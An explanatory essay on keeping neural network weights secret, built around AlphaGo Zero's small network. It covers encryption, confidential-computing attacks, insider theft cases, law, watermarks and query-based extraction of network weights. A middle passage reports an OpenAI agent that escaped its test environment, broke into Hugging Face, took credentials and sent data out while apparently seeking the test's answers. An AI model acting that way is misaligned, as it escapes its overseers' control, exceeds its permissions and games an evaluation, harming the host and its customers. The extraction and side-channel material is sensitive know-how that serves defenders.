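Small models are probably most at risk from casual copying. A 186 MB network runs on a single good graphics card, so a researcher might copy it to test an idea at home or to send a colleague the latest version, and may not think of the copy as sensitive. People have little reason to copy a 1 TB model to a laptop, which could not run it and might not have room for it. Over a few years, copies of a small model could easily end up in dozens of places that its owner has forgotten.

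These copies can also be hard to find. A search program can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But a quantised copy, which probably plays almost as well, has a different fingerprint and size. To find it, the program would have to look inside files for anything that resembles the model.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number as low as a few dozen, while others found such a cut unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. RAND's solution is to give researchers a restricted interface that lets them run experiments on the model but not read out the full set of weights. Most of their work does not require the full set.

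Backups are easier to protect, because nobody needs to run a model from one. The company can encrypt them and keep the keys elsewhere. It can also make every encrypted backup useless at once by destroying the keys, which is more reliable than finding and deleting the files.

### The inference server

An inference server is a machine that runs the trained model to respond to users' requests. The server's operators, the data centre's administrators and anyone who breaks in through the public service can reach the weights. Ordinary users see only the model's answers.

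The weights can be encrypted on the server's disk. Encryption scrambles a file so that it is useless without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try, whether the file is 46 MB or 1 TB. This makes encryption the best protection for a small model, because a thief who copies the encrypted file in a few seconds still needs to get the key.

To run the model, however, the server has to decrypt the weights, because an encrypted weight has no usable relation to the original number and multiplying by it would give a meaningless result. The server fetches the key, decrypts the file and keeps the readable weights in memory for as long as it serves users. Anyone who controls the machine during that time can in principle read them. Cryptographers have methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a program that evaluates 1,600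 positions per move.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip can also prove which program it is running by signing a statement, a step called attestation. The model's owner checks the statement and sends the key for the weights only if a genuine chip is running the approved program. A hosting company could then run the model without being able to read its weights.

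RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND still considered it too immature for production use. RAND includes it in SL4 "when available". Researchers have since shown several ways the protection can fail.

Confidential computing does not prevent flaws in the approved program from exposing the weights, because that program has to work with them in readable form. It is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to recover secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines. The keys included some that Intel processors use for attestation, and someone with such a key could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The people who run the data centre have the easiest physical access to its servers,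 and confidential computing is supposed to shut them out.

An attacker can also learn from encrypted memory without decrypting it. Some chips always turn the same value at the same address into the same scrambled data, so an observer can see when a value recurs. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on faster protected computation for devices, cites *Hypertheft*, an attack of this type that targets neural network weights. Running a whole network in the protected part of a chip is slow, so some designs protect only certain layers and leave the rest on an ordinary GPU, where an attacker can study them. *No Privacy Left Outside*, which *Amulet* also cites, criticizes this common compromise.

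The owner of a network this small may be able to keep all 46 MB inside the protected area, leaving no part exposed, if they accept the loss of speed. The protected area is the only place along the file's route where small size clearly helps the defender.

### A third-party host

Many developers rent their computers from a cloud provider or let another company run the model. The model's security then also depends on the host's staff and systems, and on those of any customer who receives a copy. As of 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models apparently leaked through outsiders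 who had received the weights legitimately, which encryption in the developer's own storage could not have prevented.

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the agent had escaped from its test environment. Hugging Face believes it was looking for the solutions to the test.

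Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that the agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The agent had also gained control of individual machines and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models, and its checks of published software packages found no problems.

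According to a later, more detailed timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest they were connected with the test. It also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face says the incident affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages.

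So there is no evidence that the agent stole anyone's model. However, all of these findings come from the victim, Hugging Face, and rest on the records it recovered, which cover about 17,600 actions. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction of its databases on the machines it examined, which is a narrower claim than saying nothing left the company.

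The break-in still helps in judging how a small private model would have fared. The agent was active for about four and a half days and sent its results out through Hugging Face's own programming interface and through datasets on the site. People upload and download models there all day, so another 186 MB would hardly have stood out. If the agent had wanted a private Go network and had found a readable copy, the file's size would not have stopped it. Most models on the site are public, though, and a thief doesn't need to break in to get them. The greater danger for those models is that an intruder alters them without anyone noticing.

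A second host, Modal Labs, had a smaller role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agent used a system on Modal, which runs other people's code, as its base for the attack. The agent got in because a Modal customer had left an access point open to the public. Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. A model's owner can therefore choose a well-defended host and still leave the model unprotected through their own mistake.

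OpenAI later said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype involved and closed it to researchers. These steps give a model that nobody is going to run all the protection encryption can offer, but they would not work for a model in daily use.

### A customer's device

A model on a customer's phone or computer is held by someone the developer does not know. That person can examine the device for years, and the developer will receive no log or alarm. The model may be encrypted, but if the app has to work offline, the key must also be on the device.

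*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), the first large study of how well apps protect their models, examined 1,468 mobile apps that used machine learning and found that 41% had no protection at all. Models could be extracted from 66% of the rest using simple methods that observe an app while it runs. About four in five of the apps therefore had models that could be obtained.

The study is six years old, and protection may have improved since. More recent papers, such as *NeuroDeX* (2025), often repeat its figures, but this is not new evidence. *NeuroDeX* also cites a later tool, DeMistify, which extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them. Running a model taken from a phone app is easier than running AlphaGo Fan from its bare weights would be, because the app also contains the software that prepares the network's input.

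In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang and Asante (2026) collected 1,137 files in CoreML, Apple's format for storing trained models. The files came from Apple's system software for phones, tablets, computers and television boxes, and from two devices. The models do small jobs such as filtering spam or predicting battery use. One test device had 320 model files. Agyemang and Asante also converted 155 previously unreadable bundles into models that ordinary software can load.

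They also reversed one model's output on seven of eight test inputs by changing 16 bytes of its weights, the size of four 4-byte weights. The eighth was a tie. They saw no check that would have detected the change while the model was running. They did this on a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, so the test shows that someone with full control of a device can change the models on it as well as copy them, but not that an outsider could alter the models on other people's phones.

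Small size is a disadvantage here because it lets a developer put the model on a phone. AlphaGo Zero's 46 MB network would fit in an ordinary app. A developer who wanted to sell a Go app but keep the weights secret would do better to run the network on a server and send only the moves to the phone.

### Side channels

Someone with physical access to a device can sometimes learn the weights without opening the file. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the chip also gives off faint electromagnetic signals. These traces are called side channels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models in mobile devices, includes extraction through power use.

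In *CSI NN*, published in 2019, Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek recovered the layout and weights of small networks from two microcontrollers, the simple chips found in household appliances, by measuring their electromagnetic signals. They needed a probe right next to the chip and had to know the network's inputs. Such chips have only kilobytes of memory, so the networks were far smaller than AlphaGo's.

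The method recovers the weights piece by piece, so the effort grows with their number. AlphaGo Zero's 46.4 million weights would be much harder to recover than those of the networks in the experiment, but much easier than those of a model with a trillion weights. A GPU or TPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, which makes it harder to isolate the signal of a single weight. Most thieves with this kind of access would find it easier to copy the file itself.

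RAND's experts disagreed about side channels more than about most other subjects. RAND does not call for most of the defences against them until SL5. Those defences include adding random noise to the signals and making every answer take the same time.

### What developers say about their security

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it was applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop most attackers short of states, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The two are not equivalent, however, because Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of the threats ASL-3 covers, while RAND regards insiders as one of the main threats that SL3 must address.

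Outside assessments are cautious. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that companies had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. RAND writes that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting these. That is a guess about the lower levels only, and it does not confirm any particular company's claim. Outsiders know much less about the upper levels, which matter most against states.

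The 2026 report also covers secrets even smaller than AlphaGo's weights, such as techniques simple enough for an employee to pass on in a short conversation or a visitor to pick up from a screen. Limits on data transfers could not protect these secrets. RAND lists 44 attack vectors for them but still considers the problem manageable, mainly by controlling who learns what. The same approach suits a small weights file. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's techniques itself, so only the weights and the code were left to protect.

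### Legal duties to protect weights

California, New York and the European Union now have rules on the security of AI models. The rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, regardless of file size. Whether they would cover AlphaGo Zero therefore depends on how many arithmetic operations its training took.

The figures that DeepMind published allow a rough estimate. The larger network uses nearly all of its weights once for each of the 361 points on the board, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. One evaluation of a position therefore takes about

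2 × 46 million × 361 ≈ 33 billion operations.

The 40-day run consisted of 29 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. Assuming 200 moves per game and one evaluation per simulation, that makes

29 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9.3 trillion evaluations,

and a total of about 3 × 10^23 operations. Adjusting the weights took less than 1% as much again, because nearly all of the work went into playing the games. If the average game was longer or shorter than 200 moves, the total changes in proportion, but it would not change by a factor of ten.

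California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 300 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers. The law does not set a minimum standard such as SL3. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same training threshold.

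The EU sets a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model above 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. They can sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories are expected to state which attackers, including insiders, their defences are meant to stop. AlphaGo Zero is below the threshold by a factor of about 30.

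All three rules cover only models that can do many different tasks, so a Go program would fall outside them even if it were trained with more computation. AlphaGo Zero's network can only evaluate Go positions. A company that trained a similar network today would have no special duty to protect its weights, though a thief would still break ordinary laws against computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets.

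The EU code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that its developer has made public. Superhuman Go programs have been free to download since 2018, so even if the code covered Go, the duty to protect a new program would apply only if it were stronger than all of them.

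## What an insider can take

An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to the model or the systems that hold it, such as a researcher who runs experiments on the weights, a storage administrator, or an employee of a customer that has received a copy. Opening the weights file may be part of their ordinary work. Encryption protects a small file well against a thief who copies it without the key, but an insider usually has the key already.

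An insider can also bypass the network and any egress limit by carrying the file out on a memory card or drive. The table gives rough copying times for AlphaGo Zero's larger network and for a language model with a trillion one-byte weights, assuming typical write speeds.

| Device | Writing speed | Time for 186 MB | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap memory stick | 10 MB per second | 19 seconds | 28 hours |
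| good memory card | 100 MB per second | 2 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| portable solid-state drive | 1,000 MB per second | 0.2 seconds | 17 minutes |

An insider with half an hour alone at the right machine could copy a terabyte onto a drive smaller than a wallet. But they would have to bring the drive on purpose, and the machine would have to be one that can read the whole model. AlphaGo Zero would fit on almost any device. A phone with 128 GB of storage could hold nearly 700 copies of the network, and a researcher's own workstation might well have the file on it.

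### Leaks of weights

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from outsiders who had permission to hold a copy. Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or 130 GB at 2 bytes each.

The Mistral leak came to light in January 2024, when a model with 70 billion weights appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that it was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. He blamed an employee of one of Mistral's customers but did not say whether the watermark had identified that customer. Neither company seems to have sued anyone over its leak, and both later released stronger models for anyone to download. Both leaks happened even though the files were hundreds of times larger than AlphaGo Zero's network.

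### Thefts of code and documents

The court cases against employees are about other things. The best documented is the case against Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models that ran on it. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account, after converting them to another format, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, one Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer and he founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.

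The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges covered Google's TPUs, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but no model weights. The US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, puts the material at more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, 2,000 pages would take up about 6 MB, less than AlphaGo Fan's two networks at one byte per weight. Documents with diagrams would be larger.

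Google had many of the usual defences. It logged file transfers, used software to watch for some kinds of data leaving the company, and restricted sensitive documents to employees who needed them. An alarm went off if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door somewhere else. But Ding uploaded an average of only about three files a day, and working with such files was a legitimate part of his job.

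Google first noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It searched the logs of his past activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had been logged 19 months before.

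A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Chhabria found that too lenient and sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage decision, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

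In a second case, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, in late August 2025. Li had quit after accepting a job at OpenAI, and had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports that xAI's routine security monitoring detected the copying on 11 August. xAI claims that Li then admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, that he had taken files and tried to cover his tracks. These are one side's claims, but the court that issued a temporary order against Li found that xAI would probably win on the trade-secret claim, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*.

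Two older cases show how much data insiders have taken. Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving car division, copied 9.7 GB of confidential designs and testing documents before leaving in 2016, according to Calcalist. That is 52 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger network. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. In June 2009, on his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-speed trading code to a server in Germany. The FBI arrested him four weeks later.

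Several cases in 2026 have involved hardware secrets. In February, US prosecutors charged two former Google employees and one of their husbands with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's phones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). In July, Apple sued over hardware files that a former engineer had allegedly downloaded after he started working at OpenAI. Apple says a software bug had left him with access to its file servers, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. OpenAI has since accused a former employee of taking more than 100 hardware files to Apple, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. Apple told OpenAI that it had found no evidence of this.

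None of these employees was charged or sued over weights. This may be partly because the weights were better protected. It is probably also because designs and code stay useful after the next model comes out, which makes them more valuable to an engineer who wants to found a company or impress a new employer. Court cases also cover only the thefts that a company discovered and chose to report, so someone who copied a weights file once and kept quiet might never appear in them. The incentives may have been different at DeepMind, which published its method.

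### Fewer people with access

The simplest defence is to let fewer people read the file. Suppose that each of n people with access has the same small chance q of taking a copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that any one person with access takes the weights, is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one person does is 63% at a company where 1,000 people can read them and 3% where 30 can. For a team of 12, the size of AlphaGo's core team, it is 1.2%. The value of q is invented, and some people are more likely to steal than others, but the formula shows why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people. Limiting access works equally well for a file of any size. The drawback is that researchers without access have to ask someone else to run their experiments, or not run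 them at all.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy or export the weights until a colleague agrees. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going along with a theft, the chance that both would is one in a million. In practice, the second person adds less protection than that because colleagues trust each other. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his Google building on three days at his request, which made him appear to be at work. Someone who will do that as a favour might also approve an export without asking many questions. Approval takes time whenever researchers need the file, so it suits rare actions, such as sending a model to a customer, better than daily work. It does not depend on the model's size either, provided that the small file has no unguarded copies.

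### Working without the file

With the restricted interface that RAND recommends, a researcher studying AlphaGo Zero could submit a thousand positions to a protected machine and get back the move probabilities, or test how removing a layer changes the network's strength. The weights would never reach the researcher's computer.

The protection is complete only if the results contain no weights. Researchers sometimes need to inspect the weights themselves, for example to find out why training has gone wrong, and each inspection reveals part of the model. The risk this creates depends on the model's size. If the interface let each person take out 1 MB of weights per day, someone who saved all of it could assemble AlphaGo Zero's 46 MB network in 46 days, while a one-terabyte model would take a million days. The owner of a small model would therefore have to restrict inspections much more tightly,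 or keep a running total of how much each person has taken out.

The interface also hinders researchers more than the other defences do. They cannot try a new tool on the model until someone has installed it on the protected side, and they take longer to find faults when they can't examine everything on their own machine.

Logging barely affects employees, apart from reducing their privacy, but security staff have to decide which of many innocent-looking records to follow up. An alarm based on volume might catch someone who copies a terabyte, but a single read of a 186 MB file looks like the start of an experiment. A better alarm for a small model would go off when someone reads the weights from an unusual machine or shortly before leaving the company. Ding resigned three and a half weeks after his last known upload, and Li had already accepted OpenAI's offer at the time of the alleged copying.

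### Watermarks that identify a copy

If everyone with access gets an identical file, a leaked copy cannot be traced to its recipient. A watermark solves this by making each copy slightly different. In a common design, the owner chooses a secret pattern of pluses and minuses for each recipient's copy, one for each marked weight, and shifts those weights up or down by a tiny amount to match.

To check a leaked copy, the owner subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by the plus or minus one at that place in a recipient's pattern, and adds up the results. If the copy came from that recipient, the shifts add up to n × d. Other small changes, such as the rounding errors from quantisation, go up about as often as down and mostly cancel. If their typical size is s, they add up to only about s × √n. The mark therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of

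(n × d) ÷ (s × √n) = (d ÷ s) × √n.

Even if each shift is only a hundredth of the typical rounding error, the combined shifts in a network with AlphaGo Zero's 46.4 million weights would be 68 times the typical combined rounding error. Chance alone would practically never produce even a factor of 10. For a trillion weights, the factor is 10,000. Larger models can hide a mark better, but AlphaGo Zero's network is easily large enough for one. This calculation assumes the thief only compresses the file. Extensive retraining or a deliberate attempt to remove the mark could change the weights in ways that do not cancel out.

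Watermarks barely interfere with researchers' work, although two colleagues' copies may give very slightly different outputs, which makes debugging harder. The main weakness is that the owner can't check a leaked file for a watermark without obtaining it first. The owner will probably trace weights that a thief posts online, but is unlikely to trace weights that the thief only runs at home. Watermarks therefore work mostly as a deterrent, and only against insiders who know about them.

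### What an insider can pass on in conversation

An insider can also take the knowledge of how to build the model without taking the file. RAND's July 2026 report covers this knowledge, which is harder to guard than weights because it is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. The study's participants considered it highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs, to recruit staff or exploit careless talk and similar human weaknesses. An employee can accidentally reveal a technique in a conference talk.

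According to RAND, better methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind who learned all of these methods would need only an eighth as much computation for the same result. A single insider would rarely know that much, and RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means limiting what each insider knows.

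Whatever the model's file size, protecting what employees know is hard on researchers, who often get ideas by hearing about other people's projects. At the upper levels, RAND's measures include isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more when protecting this knowledge than when protecting weights, because a company can lock a file away without changing how its employees talk to each other.

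A recent arrest at OpenAI fits this concern about conversations. On 30 September 2026, the company found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with trying to intercept conversations. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings, and he has not been convicted. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office*, the device's contents were encrypted and inaccessible.

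Most of AlphaGo's method is public, so an insider today could add little beyond the code and a record of what had failed. Before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in October 2017, an insider could have told a rival two much more valuable facts in less than a minute: the program became stronger when it learned without human games, and one network could replace two. The rival would still have had to train the network, which is a much larger job than copying a file, but would have known that the effort was likely to succeed.

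### The law on copied weights

Trade-secret law is probably the owner's best legal protection for weights. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. British law has a similar definition. Unpublished weights on a restricted server would probably qualify, but AlphaGo's published method would not. The Ding indictment describes Google's badges, logs and staff training at length because of the reasonable-steps requirement. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Ding's defence rested largely on arguing that the documents were not trade secrets, an argument the jury rejected.

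In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned Aleynikov's conviction because the code was not a physical object, and so could not be stolen "goods", and because Goldman had never meant to sell the trading system. Under the law at the time, the second reason might also have protected someone who copied AlphaGo, which DeepMind never sold. Congress changed the trade-secret statute later in 2012. New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under state law, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld a conviction because a copy on a server's disk has a physical form. The same reasoning would cover a weights file.

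Companies that hire an insider are harder to hold liable. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI for the second time and did not allow another amendment. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* says that even with proof of copying, it may be impossible to establish whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model. Stolen weights are easier to recognise. Two networks that start from different random numbers practically never end up with the same millions of weights, so a close match would be strong evidence of copying. To make the comparison, the owner would need a court order or some other way to see the rival's file.

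Copyright protection for a model's weights is doubtful. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). People write the training code and choose the settings, but an automatic procedure sets each weight. AlphaGo Zero even generated its own training games. British law has a rule for computer-generated works, but it is unclear whether the rule covers weights, and the government has consulted on abolishing it. In March 2023, Meta cited copyright when it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but no court ruled on the claim.

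The difference between copyright and trade secret protection matters most after a leak. Copyright would still apply to a file that thousands of strangers had downloaded, but a trade secret can lose its protection once it is public. The owner could still sue the insider, who has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, but might have no claim against someone who later downloads the file in good faith.

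The United States can also sanction foreign companies that knowingly benefit from significant trade-secret theft, under a law it first used in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. In October, it sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

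## Copying a model from its answers

Someone who cannot get a model's weights file may still be able to copy the model using only its answers, which is called extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an accurate copy, which does the task as well as the original, from a faithful copy, which gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. For example, AlphaGo misjudged Lee Sedol's 78th move in their fourth game in Seoul and went on to lose. A faithful copy would have made the same mistake, but an accurate one might have answered the move well.

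A company building a rival product needs a copy that is accurate, preferably without the original's mistakes. An attacker needs fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the original's answers, right or wrong, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too. Jagielski and colleagues designed trick images using their most faithful copies, and the images fooled the originals every time.

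### A linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A linear model with n inputs has n weights and one bias, and a copier can find all of them with n + 1 queries. If every input is zero, the answer is the bias, b. If the first input is 1 and the rest are zero, the answer is w₁ + b, and subtracting b leaves the first weight, w₁. Repeating this for each of the other inputs gives the remaining weights. A model that prices flats from their floor area, age and distance to a station has three inputs, so copying it takes four queries. Other input values also work if the answers give n + 1 independent equations. Fewer queries are not enough, because there are n + 1 unknown numbers.

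In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of reasoning against commercial prediction services. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these services returned precise confidence scores along with their answers, which made it possible to copy logistic regression models and decision trees. Logistic regression passes the result of a linear model through a fixed curve to get a probability, so the copier can undo the curve and solve the equations. For neural networks, Tramèr's team settled for training an imitation.

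### Recovering a network exactly

Many neural networks, including AlphaGo's, pass their sums through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The sums that come out of such a network are linear in pieces. If one input changes steadily, they follow a straight line until some unit switches on or off, and the line bends at that point.

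A network with one input and one unit shows what a bend reveals:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) + 1.

The output stays at 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every 1 that x rises. A copier who finds the bend and the slope can write down 6 × max(0, x − 2) + 1, which gives the same answer for every x. The weights in this formula differ from the original ones, though, and no further question could reveal the originals. Larger networks have the same ambiguity, and the order of their units is also arbitrary. A copier can therefore at best produce a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every possible input.

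If the model has many inputs, the copier measures how much the slope changes along each one at a bend. These changes are proportional to the weights leading into the unit that switches there. The copier then uses further queries to find out on which side of the bend the unit is active. Once the copier knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the next layer as the new first one.

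Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with a single hidden layer, which is a layer of units between input and output. Copying a network with 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 weights took 1.2 million, or 12 queries per weight in both cases. The copies of the smaller networks gave the same answers as the originals on all 10,000 test images, and the copies of the largest differed on two.

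The same rate does not hold for deep networks. If it did, copying AlphaGo Zero's larger network would take about 560 million queries. In training, the program evaluated about 4,000 positions per second, so it could answer that many in 39 hours, and the number of weights would not be much of an obstacle by itself.

### Why depth, rounding and bare answers get in the way

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that model extraction is a codebreaking problem. Like a neural network, a cipher alternates linear steps with small nonlinear ones, and codebreakers learn about its key by observing how small changes to the input alter the output. Their attack recovered a network with 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. The attack could handle up to three hidden layers, but the 100,000-weight network had only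 one, according to Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. In the slides for a talk, Carlini and colleagues answered "Yes.*" to whether a copier can extract the hidden weights, with a long list of conditions attached to the asterisk. The network must be small, have few layers, and compute with 64-bit numbers.

Depth causes several problems. Bends from all the layers appear together in the output, and the copier has to work out which layer each one came from. The copier can freely set only the first layer's inputs, and can influence a later layer's inputs only through the layers before it. Small measurement errors in each layer also increase the errors in the next. A ReLU that is off outputs zero, which hides the weights that lead out of it.

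*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this last effect matters. The attack had help that no outsider would have, including the network's internal values and true weights. In eight attempts on the largest network tested, the attack still recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer. When the researchers replaced the ReLUs with "leaky" ones, which shrink negative numbers instead of erasing them, the attack recovered between 51 and 57 units there.

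Rounding hinders the copier, who measures slopes by comparing the answers to two almost identical inputs. If the service rounds its answers to a few digits, the two answers come out the same and the slope appears to be zero.

Many services return only a label, such as "cat", without any scores. The copier can then find where the label changes, but can't see how the scores vary in between. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports recovering a network with 100,000 weights from labels alone, in several hours on one processor core. In 2025, a team that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir presented a label-only attack for which the work required grows polynomially with the size of the network, meaning roughly as a fixed power of it rather than exponentially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction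 Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes that the growth is always polynomial. A single unit that is almost always on can stop the attack until the copier finds an input that switches it off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

### The largest networks recovered

In 2024, Canales-Martínez, Shamir and others reported extracting a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. This often-cited figure overstates the progress because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the experiment assumed that the copier already knew the size of every weight and only had to find out whether it was positive or negative. At the time, the method for finding the sizes did not work beyond the third layer.

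The next table lists attacks that started from the answers alone. I have calculated some of the weight counts from the published layouts.

| Experiment | Hidden layers | Weights | What the copier saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | full-precision outputs | same label on 99.98% of test images |
| the same, corrected by extra training | 1 | 400,000 | full-precision outputs | same label on 99.31% of test images |
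| Liu and colleagues | 8 | about 25,000 | full-precision outputs | almost all weights, with very small errors on 73% of the input space |
| Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* | 2 | about 55,000 | full-precision outputs | all weights and the network's layout |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) | 6 | about 14,000 | labels only | same label on over 98% of random inputs |

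Shen and colleagues dropped the assumption, used in earlier attacks, that the copier knows the number and width of the network's layers. Their method guesses the width of a layer and checks whether the recovered numbers fit together, which they do only when the guess is right. Copying their largest network took between 8 and 14 million queries, or at least 150 per weight. Because of the extra hidden layer and the unknown layout, each weight took more than ten times as many queries as in the one-layer experiments.

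AlphaGo Zero's larger network has more than a hundred times as many weights as the largest network in the table. The difference in depth probably matters more. AlphaGo Zero's 40 blocks contain 79 convolutional layers, while the deepest network in the table has eight hidden layers.

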